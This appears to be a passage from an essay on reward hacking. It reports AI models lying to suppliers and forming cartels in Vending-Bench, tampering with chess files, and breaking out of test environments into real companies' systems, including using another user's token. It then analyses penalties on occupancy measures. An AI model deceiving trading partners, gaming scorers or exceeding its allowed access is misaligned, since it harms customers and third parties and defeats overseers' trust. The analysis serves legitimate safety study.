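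Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the task harder and extended it to a simulated year. Suppliers may now go out of business or try to cheat the model, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. According to the prompt, the model's creators will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest average balance, $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had $15,515, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

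Andon Labs also reads the models' emails, notes and reasoning. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In a separate mode called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can write to each other.

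| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, took no part in cartels |

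Most of these findings come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The balances are from games in which each model ran its business alone.

### Lies, cartels and refunds

On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. It wrote to a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had requested and its supplier had refused. The competitor matched the false price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted months.

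An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, told a supplier that it was a loyal customer buying more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had in fact ordered from the supplier's competitors, but the claim won it a 40% price cut, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. Grok 4.7 added to its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The best-documented false promise to a rival comes from an Arena game in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the competitors charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point Opus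 5 recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later moved toward similar schemes.

Customers did badly over refunds. Opus 5 paid out a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it had not. According to the business magazine Inc., Anthropic itself presented Opus 4.6's record Vending-Bench profit in the model's system card, the developer's report on its testing.

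The pattern varies across models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels and a lower balance than in earlier Claude models, and no deception. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

### Harm without much novelty

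Little of this would surprise a wholesaler. Buyers routinely invent competing quotes, shops delay refunds, and governments wrote laws against cartels because human sellers kept forming them. The day-200 email used an old trick, though scaling every price down by the same fraction took more arithmetic than most people would bother with.

The false promise about the $2.15 floor is also a textbook case. Suppose three sellers charge $2.15 and evenly split 30 customers a day, who each buy one drink. Each seller earns 10 × $0.65 = $6.50. If one drops to $2.14 and every customer takes the cheapest drink, that seller earns 30 × $0.64 = $19.20 and the others earn nothing. Economists have used arithmetic like this for generations to explain why cartels collapse.

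The tactics hurt different parties. The fake soda quote cost the new supplier up to 35 cents a can, if it would otherwise have charged $1.35. A cartel hurts customers while it holds together, but if it collapses, customers save a little money and the sellers who kept their word are hurt. The 11 broken truces are therefore evidence that Opus 5 is unreliable, but they shouldn't be counted as 11 harms to the public. Refusing a refund costs one customer the price of a drink or a snack.

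The boat behaved bizarrely but harmed no one, while the vending models used familiar business tactics that would harm real suppliers and customers. A monitor for strange behaviour could miss the cartel, just as it could miss the farmers who emptied their aquifer.

The refunds fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which optimization pushes any variable the objective omits to its lowest value. Opus 5's refunds averaged about $1.42 per run, close to their minimum of zero. The harm was limited to a few customers losing the price of a snack.

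GPT-6 Astra, though, earned more than any other model in the table and never lied, so optimizing for money did not force the models to cheat. Some lies clearly paid, as the $1.00 soda did, so a system that optimized only its balance would presumably lie whenever it expected to get away with it. Astra's restraint must come from something besides the score, most likely its training. OpenAI rewarded the boat for points over many rounds of practice, whereas the vending models receive their objective as a few sentences in a prompt, after they have already learned how to behave.

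It is also hard to know how seriously the models take their customers. According to 新智元, Andon Labs found that Fable 5.2 recognized it was in a test and recalled details of the paper describing that test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that the people it dealt with were fake. A model might lie to a supplier only because it believes the supplier is imaginary, or behave well only because it recognizes the test.

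### Steady selling

The objective in Vending-Bench has no ceiling, because a balance can always be a dollar higher. Yet the highest balance so far, $16,484, works out to a profit of only about $44 a day, partly because of the market.

In the first version of the test, each product has a reference price, a normal daily sales figure and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. For example, a drink might cost the model $1.00 and sell 10 units a day at its reference price of $2.00. If its elasticity is −2, a price 25% above the reference cuts sales by 50%. At a price of *p* dollars, daily sales are 10 × (3 − *p*) and daily profit is (*p* − 1) × 10 × (3 − *p*).

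At $2.00, the model makes a profit of $10 a day. At $1.50 it sells 15 drinks and makes $7.50, and at $2.50 it sells 5 and also makes $7.50. At $3.00 nobody buys. The best price is in the middle of the range, even though the objective is to make as much money as possible. The delivery van went to 120 km/h because nothing in its objective counted against going faster. Here, customers buy less as the price rises, and the lost sales reduce the money the model is maximizing.

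The machine in that version has 12 slots. Twelve such drinks would earn at most $120 a day before the fee, and the program also cuts sales when a machine offers too many products. Extra cash doesn't bring more people to the machine, so money can't multiply as it might for a company that can open a second shop. Andon Labs says that the top models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. The money in a winning year comes from repetition, as the boat's points do, with the model restocking, collecting coins and writing emails several thousand times.

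The formula still leaves some ways to grow. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor so dependent on it for wholesale supplies that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This would have gotten it past the limit of 12 slots, because it would also have profited from someone else's machine. Andon Labs describes the plan as power-seeking. It is the clearest sign in Vending-Bench that an open-ended score can lead a system to seek control over more than its designers gave it. The plan involved only one street in San Francisco, and a larger market would leave more room for such plans.

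### The walls of the simulator

The actions in Vending-Bench are much less restricted than those of the boat. A model can write anything in an email, but the email can't affect any real person, because the supplier is another language model and a formula simulates the customers. The model is therefore limited mainly by the states it can reach, and only slightly by the score or the available actions.

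In one run of the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived. When it couldn't stock the machine, it decided to close the business, and it was confused when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account. It then tried to contact the FBI. With a working email account, it would have sent a message based on this confusion to a real person.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that designers commonly assume an agent can't affect the specification of its task. This is true in a sealed simulator. The boat, for example, could collect points only by hitting targets and had no access to the memory that held the total. But a system at work in the world might alter the computer that stores its reward, or influence the people whose preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

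Andon Labs has since removed some of the constraints. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for profit with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a US bank account per business. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. One business, which sold same-day funeral programs, was down $503 after two sales.

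Seventy-seven hours is too short to tell whether a business will work, let alone what a model would do with a successful one. The rules also banned cold outreach and required easy refunds, which ruled out some of the conduct seen in the simulator. Still, the open-ended goal produced nothing extreme. The models had little money, little time and customers who were free to ignore them.

Anthropic had a similar experience in 2025, when a version of Claude ran a real shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. In that case, Anthropic employees took advantage of the optimizer by talking it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

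Weak business skills are a poor substitute for a hard limit on what a model can do, because models keep getting better at business. The best Vending-Bench 2 balance has risen by roughly $822 for each month between model releases. We also can't assume that a model with real tools will stay within its permissions. In other tests of Opus 4.6, researchers asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but didn't give it the necessary credentials. It found another user's access token and used it without permission.

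## Language models that tampered with a chess game

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, asked language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player. Unlike the boat in Coast Runners, which could not reach the memory that held its score, the models could work on the computer that ran the game. Some of them tried to win by tampering with the game instead of playing it.

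### The experiment

Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish ran the first trials between 10 January and 13 February. According to TIME, they tested seven models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. Most are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The researchers told the model to win against "a powerful chess engine", to look around and to play Black. The model entered its moves through a shell, a text interface that also let it read and change files and start other programs. The researchers also told it to repeat a cycle of noting what its last command had revealed, updating its plan and choosing the next command. It wrote its reasoning on a scratchpad that they could read.

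In one game, o1-preview was losing. It wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", and edited the file that stored the board position. The new position was so good for Black that Stockfish resigned. In other runs, according to BGR's *AI like ChatGPT o1 and DeepSeek R1 might cheat to win* (2025), the model tried to replace Stockfish with a dummy program, or to start a second copy of Stockfish and get moves from it.

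### How often the models tampered

TIME reported that o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%, while R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Other sources support the o1-preview figures. Mindplex's *AI models cheat at chess without being told* (2025), which draws on MIT Technology Review, gives 45 attempts and seven wins in 122 games. Ward (2026) notes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that the August 2025 version of Palisade's paper gives an attempt rate of 36% over 123 runs. The R1 figure is less certain because Mindplex gives 11 attempts in 74 games, which is 15%, so someone may have confused a count with a percentage.

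BGR divides o1-preview's runs differently. It counts 71 runs without tampering, all of which the model lost, and 52 with tampering, of which the model won seven. The total is also 123, but the tampering rate is 42%. Deciding whether a muddled run counts as an attempt takes judgment, and Ward reports that Palisade's judges disagreed on up to a quarter of runs. By either count, most attempts failed.

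The later version of the paper added newer models. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by ordinary play. Palisade had switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mode, but the model still tampered with the game on the standard prompt, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not done.

Neither o1 nor o3-mini, which might have been expected to behave like o1-preview, tried to tamper with the game. But both had an unusual number of technical failures, so nobody can tell whether they declined to tamper or never got far enough to try. The models were also changing during the study. Volkov told TIME that o1-preview had tampered more often in preliminary tests, but that the rate then dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, and the team left those tests out. For this reason, Ladish regards all the numbers as approximate.

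### The board and the computer behind it

Anyone who saw only the result of a successful run would have seen an ordinary win for Black. The objective was as bounded as AlphaGo's, but Palisade's models could change the board itself, whereas AlphaGo could only choose where to play.

The bounded score did not discourage tampering. By BGR's count, o1-preview won none of its 71 ordinary games and 7 of the 52 in which it tampered. If a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, ordinary play averaged 0 and tampering about 0.13, so a pure optimizer of that score would have tampered every time. Against an opponent it could beat in 30% of games, the same optimizer would have played without tampering. Palisade chose an opponent that the models had almost no chance of beating honestly, so its tampering rates are a poor guide to how often models tamper with tasks they can do honestly.

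Now suppose that the model can only play through a referee program, which accepts one move at a time as text and discards anything that isn't a legal move. The model, the prompt and the objective are unchanged, but an attempt to rewrite the board is now just an invalid move. In Marklund and colleagues' terms, the attainability of an altered board file is now zero.

The outcomes of a chess game stay within the game only while the player can do nothing but make legal moves. This limit comes from the interface, the set of channels through which a system can act, rather than from the rules of chess or the goal of winning. Deep Blue and Stockfish had such an interface, but Palisade's models, which had the same goal, did not.

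Restricting part of a model's access blocks only some exploits. Palisade could have left the models their shell but kept the board and the opponent on a separate computer that accepted only moves. That would have stopped a model from editing the position or swapping the opponent for a dummy. But a model could still have run its own copy of Stockfish for advice and submitted only legal moves. The restriction would also fail if the software that checked the moves had a flaw the model could exploit.

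### Did "win" mean "win at chess"?

Palisade had not told the models to keep to legal moves, and critics of the experiment think it gave an ambiguous instruction and then blamed the models for how they interpreted it. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who considers it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with the moves available to it.

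Others have pointed out that editing a game file is often legitimate. A programmer might do it to check that Stockfish resigns hopeless positions. Someone locked in a room whose door opens only when the engine loses might do it too, and few people would call that cheating. Palisade told the model to win rather than to play, invited it to look around and gave it control of the machine, so a reasonable person could take the task for a puzzle about computers.

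Palisade's researchers concede some ambiguity but still think "cheating" is the better description. They argue that almost every game of chess has the same well-defined rules, which the models know, and that most models did not tamper when given the standard prompt.

The second argument is weak, because a model that never thought of tampering, or whose run broke down, is not evidence that the instruction was clear. The first is better, and o1-preview's remark about winning "fairly" supports it, since the model evidently had the ordinary reading of the task available. But the remark also shows the model interpreting the literal wording of its instruction, as the critics say it was.

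The prompt affected whether the models tampered with the game. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers suspected that the word "powerful" was enough to make o1-preview tamper. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not tamper with the board under the standard prompt, but did so under a different prompt that emphasized the opponent's strength.

A plain prohibition is a better test of the ambiguity theory, and Kouremetis (2026) tried one on cybersecurity tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The study ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Prompting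 against cheating increased it in four models.

Unclear instructions could therefore explain much of this kind of behaviour, perhaps three quarters of it in that study. Chess may differ, because the study used hacking exercises, where breaking into systems is part of the task.

Whether the tampering counts as "cheating" matters less for understanding what a strong optimizer can do to the world. On either reading of the prompt, the model acted on something outside the board because it could. Telling the model to play by the rules would make tampering less likely, but every file would be just as easy to change.

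### From a test machine to other people's

The models in Palisade's experiment only changed files on a test machine, and the researchers could start a fresh game afterwards, so the outcome was not extreme. The methods were very unusual for a chess player, though less so for a programmer told to beat a program. The most likely harm was that someone who trusted the recorded results would wrongly conclude that o1-preview could sometimes outplay Stockfish.

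Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* reports that the researchers thought the results added to the case that frontier models may not be on track to be safe, but did not draw a definite conclusion. That restraint seems right, because they tested a single task with no honest way to succeed.

The same conditions have since arisen by accident in a setting with more at stake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated network. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept looking for another way, and ran code on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded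 against less secure systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges, when they broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ward recounts that the models opened five customer datasets whose names suggested they contained solutions to the benchmarks. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI described them as "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

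In that description, "extreme" refers to the means. The goal was to pass a test, much as the chess models' goal was to win a game, and the intruders apparently altered nothing in Hugging Face's database. But they broke into a real company's systems, so the result was no longer harmless. Ambiguous instructions are also a weaker defence here than in the chess case. A researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research found explicit limits on targets and methods in the public ExploitGym prompts, though OpenAI may have used different prompts.

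Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had reached outside organizations. The models were told in their prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines online, so the models did not have to break out of anything. One model published malicious code that ran on fifteen real systems, including one belonging to a security company that lost credentials as a result.

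This is a clear example of the interface determining the outcome. In a real simulation, the same code would have reached only simulated machines. A model that believed its prompt could have behaved exactly as its testers wanted and still harmed strangers.

Developers also cannot assume that they know where the boundary is. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #79* that both companies had thought their test environments were secure. Still, the damage was well within the range of what human criminals do every day when they steal credentials and break into companies. The incidents show that effects can escape a test, which is a precondition for an extreme outcome, but none of them led to one.

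### From 0.8% to 62.8%

o3 tampered with the chess game more than twice as often as o1-preview, an earlier and weaker model. Many people would expect this pattern to continue, since a better optimizer is better at finding loopholes. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public set of tests that makes a broader comparison possible.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using, and never reported it. That example comes from Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less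 Than Rivals*, as do several of these rates:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

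The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which is too large a gap to be noise, but smaller differences may be noise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the exact order near the top is uncertain.

Stronger models in the table don't always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models in the world, and they cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models also cheat less than older ones from the same company. Opus 5.5 cheats at less than a third of the rate of Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model in the test had a cheating rate below 20%.

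AISI reached a similar conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, but more capable models did not try consistently more often. AISI infers that the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, matter a great deal. Even Palisade's results fit this explanation better than a simple rise with capability, because o1 was stronger than o1-preview and made no attempts. The caveat about o1's technical failures still applies.

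These results are consistent with the more careful claim that a stronger optimizer with the same training and disposition would find and use more loopholes. The companies with the strongest models may also work hardest to train cheating out of them. Gray Swan compares finished products, so its figures combine how well a model can cheat with how inclined it is to do so. To separate the two, someone would have to vary capability while holding the rest of the training fixed.

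A low cheating rate in one setting also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Opus 5.5 rarely cheats on Gray Swan's tasks, but it lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of the ExploitGym agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board that OpenAI had not approved.

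Cheating can also do more harm overall while its rate falls. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect, and its own monitor may already miss some attempts. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one but each cheat does twenty times the damage, the expected damage per task doubles. A table of cheating rates would not show this change, because an altered chess position and a stolen set of credentials each count as one cheat.

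## Traffic, epidemic and blood-sugar simulators: measuring actions and outcomes separately

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) defined one number for how unusual a system's actions are and another for how unusual the resulting situations are. They used these numbers to train AI systems that managed traffic, an epidemic and a diabetic patient's insulin in simulations. They wanted to know whether designers should limit unusual actions or unusual situations to prevent reward hacking.

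### Two kinds of departure

The base policy is the ordinary behaviour from which departures are measured. In the traffic simulator, for example, it imitates a standard model of how people drive. In each state *s*, a policy π picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*), and these probabilities make up the policy's action distribution in that state.

The usual measure of how far a distribution *P* is from a distribution *Q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

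KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

To calculate the divergence, we divide each possibility's probability under *P* by its probability under *Q*, take the natural logarithm, and average the logarithms using the probabilities in *P*. The result is measured in nats and is zero when the distributions are identical. Google estimated that people would make AlphaGo's move 37 once in 10,000 times. A player certain to make such a move has a divergence from human play of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats.

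The occupancy measure describes where a policy spends its time:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γ*ᵗ* × 1{*sₜ* = *s* and *aₜ* = *a*}].

To compute a policy's occupancy measure, we run the policy many times and count the steps *t* on which it is in state *s* and takes action *a*. Each step counts less than the one before, by 1% if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A state-only version ignores the actions. To get the policy's average reward, we multiply the reward for each state and action by that pair's share in the occupancy measure, then add up the results. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore always earn the same average reward.

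Laidlaw and colleagues also use a second divergence, chi-squared:

χ²(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × (*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) − 1).

Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one, instead of the ratio's logarithm. If something becomes a thousand times as common as under the base policy, it counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

### A button and a reservoir

Suppose a machine runs for 100 steps, and at each step it can press a button that permanently drains a reservoir. The base policy presses the button with a probability of 0.01% per step. A new policy presses it with a probability of 1%. The action distribution has changed by

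0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.046 − 0.010 = 0.036 nats per step.

Both policies are very unlikely to press the button at any given step. But the chance that the reservoir is empty at the end rises from 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, about 1%, to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. With no discounting, the share of steps that begin with an empty reservoir rises from about 0.5% to 37%.

The divergence of 0.036 nats looks tiny partly because it covers a single step. Divergences from successive steps add up, and the new policy spends an average of 63 steps with the reservoir still full, so the total is about 2.3 nats. If the designers had capped the total for the whole run at 0.036 nats, the chance of draining the reservoir could not have reached 5%. A limit on actions can therefore protect the reservoir, but the limit per step has to shrink as the task gets longer.

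A large change in actions can also have no effect on the outcome. Suppose the machine instead has two buttons, A and B, that each open a sluice by one notch. The base policy presses A 99% of the time and a new policy presses B 99% of the time. The action distribution changes by 4.5 nats per step, more than a hundred times as much as before, but the water level is the same at every step. The state-only occupancy measure is therefore the same for both policies. The version that includes actions differs by 4.5 nats because it includes which button the machine pressed.

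### The guarantee

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, designers usually pick a proxy that correlates with what they want in the behaviour they expect. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow when people are driving normally. The researchers therefore require a positive correlation *r* between the proxy and the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. A policy only has to do slightly worse than the base policy to count, so reward hacking in this sense need not have an extreme outcome.

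Their main theorem says:

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [(gain in proxy)/σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The χ² term is the divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

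Suppose *r* is 0.8, so √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6. A new policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations and has a χ² of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. The bracket is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.125. The true reward must therefore have risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations, even though nobody measured it. Further optimization raises the proxy gain to 0.55 but χ² to 1. The bracket becomes 0.55 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.05, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

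A designer who maximizes the right-hand side exactly can't end up with a policy worse than the base policy, because the base policy scores zero. But for every value of *r* between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy raises the right-hand side above zero. The designer also has to know *r*, which depends on the true reward that the designer couldn't write down.

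They also prove that no penalty on action distributions alone can offer the same guarantee. The proof uses an environment with four states. The proxy and the true reward agree in two of them, with both equal to +1 in one state and −1 in the other. In state C the true reward is +1 and the proxy is −1, and in state D these values are reversed. The policy can move from C to D but can't go back.

With *r* = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, the base policy spends 10% of its discounted time in C and 10% in D, and it leaves C with a probability of 1% per step. If a new policy leaves C with a probability of 2% per step, its time in C falls to 6.7% and its time in D rises to 13.3%. The proxy goes up by 0.066 and the true reward goes down by the same amount, but the action distribution changes by only 0.004 nats in C and not at all elsewhere. If the task is made longer, with γ closer to 1 and both leaving rates correspondingly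 smaller, the change in actions shrinks toward zero while the loss stays about the same. So for any penalty weight the designer chooses, there is some environment in which the penalty is too weak.

The occupancy measures do show the change. Their χ² is about 0.022, so the theorem's penalty term is 0.8 × 0.149, or about 0.12. That exceeds the proxy's gain of 0.066, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee of improvement.

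### Five places to hack a reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these ideas in five environments:

- **Traffic:** AI-controlled cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars.
- **Epidemic:** A policy sets the level of lockdown from test results in a population modelled on COVID-19. The proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies.
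- **Blood sugar:** A policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward is a standard measure of health risk, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- **Chatbot:** A language model learns to write answers that a small reward model rates highly. A larger and more robust reward model stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot waters plants in a small grid. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato appears to be watered.

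In all five, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without limit made the true reward much worse. An AI-controlled car stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. Because nobody was merging, cars on the highway drove faster and the average speed rose, while drivers behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

The researchers had to estimate occupancy to limit it, because nobody can list every state of a traffic system. They trained a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. The higher the probability the network assigns to a situation having come from the new policy, the more unusual that situation is. The training program subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and repeats.

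The table shows the true reward (higher is better). Each figure is the median of five training runs at whichever penalty weight worked best.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Limit on actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
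| Limit on actions (χ²) | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Limit on states (χ²) | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Limit on states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The best occupancy limit beat the best action limit in all four environments where the two differ. (They are equivalent for the chatbot, because its training treats an entire answer as one action with nothing after it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use.)

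The size of the advantage varies a lot, though. In traffic, limiting actions did nearly as well as limiting states and actions together, and clearly better than limiting states alone. That makes sense because human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a limit on unusual actions rules out the hack directly. In the epidemic, even the best occupancy limit closed only about a fifth of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

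Choosing the best weight for each method also makes all of them look safer than they would be in use, because the researchers could use the true reward to choose it and a designer with only a proxy can't. In traffic, the best weight for the limit on states and actions gave −1.15, but a quarter of that weight gave −54.35, almost as bad as no limit.

### Too little insulin

The blood-sugar simulator is the best example of ordinary-looking actions with an extreme result. Its base policy imitates a standard controller tuned by the simulator's original designers. Laidlaw and colleagues compare this base policy with one that has a similar action distribution but slightly favours smaller doses, because insulin costs money. The second policy typically leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

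Small dosing errors can add up to a large change in blood sugar. Suppose food raises a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL an hour and the standard hourly dose lowers it by 50. If every dose is 2% too small, the level rises by 1 mg/dL an hour. If the body corrected none of the excess, the level would be 100 mg/dL higher after 100 hours, enough to take a patient from a normal reading to a dangerous one. A nurse who compared any single dose with the standard one would see only a 2% difference, too small to report.

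With no limit, the optimizer's health score was −599,000, compared with −72,600 for the base policy, so by this measure the patient was at about eight times the risk. The researchers tried 21 penalty weights on the action distribution, and none produced a better median score than the base policy. Weak penalties did not prevent the hack, and a KL weight of 0.003 gave −270,000. The best weight, a hundred times stronger, gave −73,400, which was safe but no improvement.

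Limiting states and actions together gave −47,600, about 86% of the way from the base policy to a policy trained on the true reward. The penalty works better here because it applies to the patient's glucose levels as well as the doses, so a somewhat smaller dose is acceptable if glucose stays in the usual range.

Like the farmers with their wells, the policy caused harm without taking any unusual action. Its objective left out the patient's health, and the simulator included states in which the patient's health was very bad. Because the patient was simulated and few doctors would choose this proxy, the experiment shows that small changes in dosing can cause such harm, but not how often a real designer would make this mistake.

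A heavier penalty wasn't always safer, either. When the penalty on states and actions was set to five times its best weight, the resulting policy scored −113,300, worse than the base policy. In theory, a very strong penalty should return the base policy, so the training itself had presumably become unreliable.

### Occupancy is not the final outcome

These results need careful interpretation when the concern is how the world ends up, because an occupancy measure averages over everything that happens along the way, and its full version also counts actions. This is an advantage in the traffic simulator, where time spent waiting on a ramp is itself the harm, but it can mislead when events are irreversible.

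Another policy for the machine with the reservoir never presses the button during the first 99 steps and always presses it on the last. Counting the starting state and the final one, the machine passes through 101 states, and the reservoir is empty in only one of them. The undiscounted state-only occupancy measure for an empty reservoir is therefore about 1%, compared with about 37% for the policy that presses the button with 1% probability at every step. Yet the policy that waits until the last step leaves the reservoir empty at the end of every run, compared with 63% of runs for the other policy.

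Discounting makes this worse because it gives late events less weight. A designer can fix the problem by letting the run continue after the button press, so that the empty reservoir counts for more of the total. Another option is to separately limit ρ(*o* | π), Marklund and colleagues' probability of an outcome given a policy. But someone has to decide in advance which outcomes to track, and an optimizer may reach one that nobody listed.

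### Choosing among the best ordinary actions

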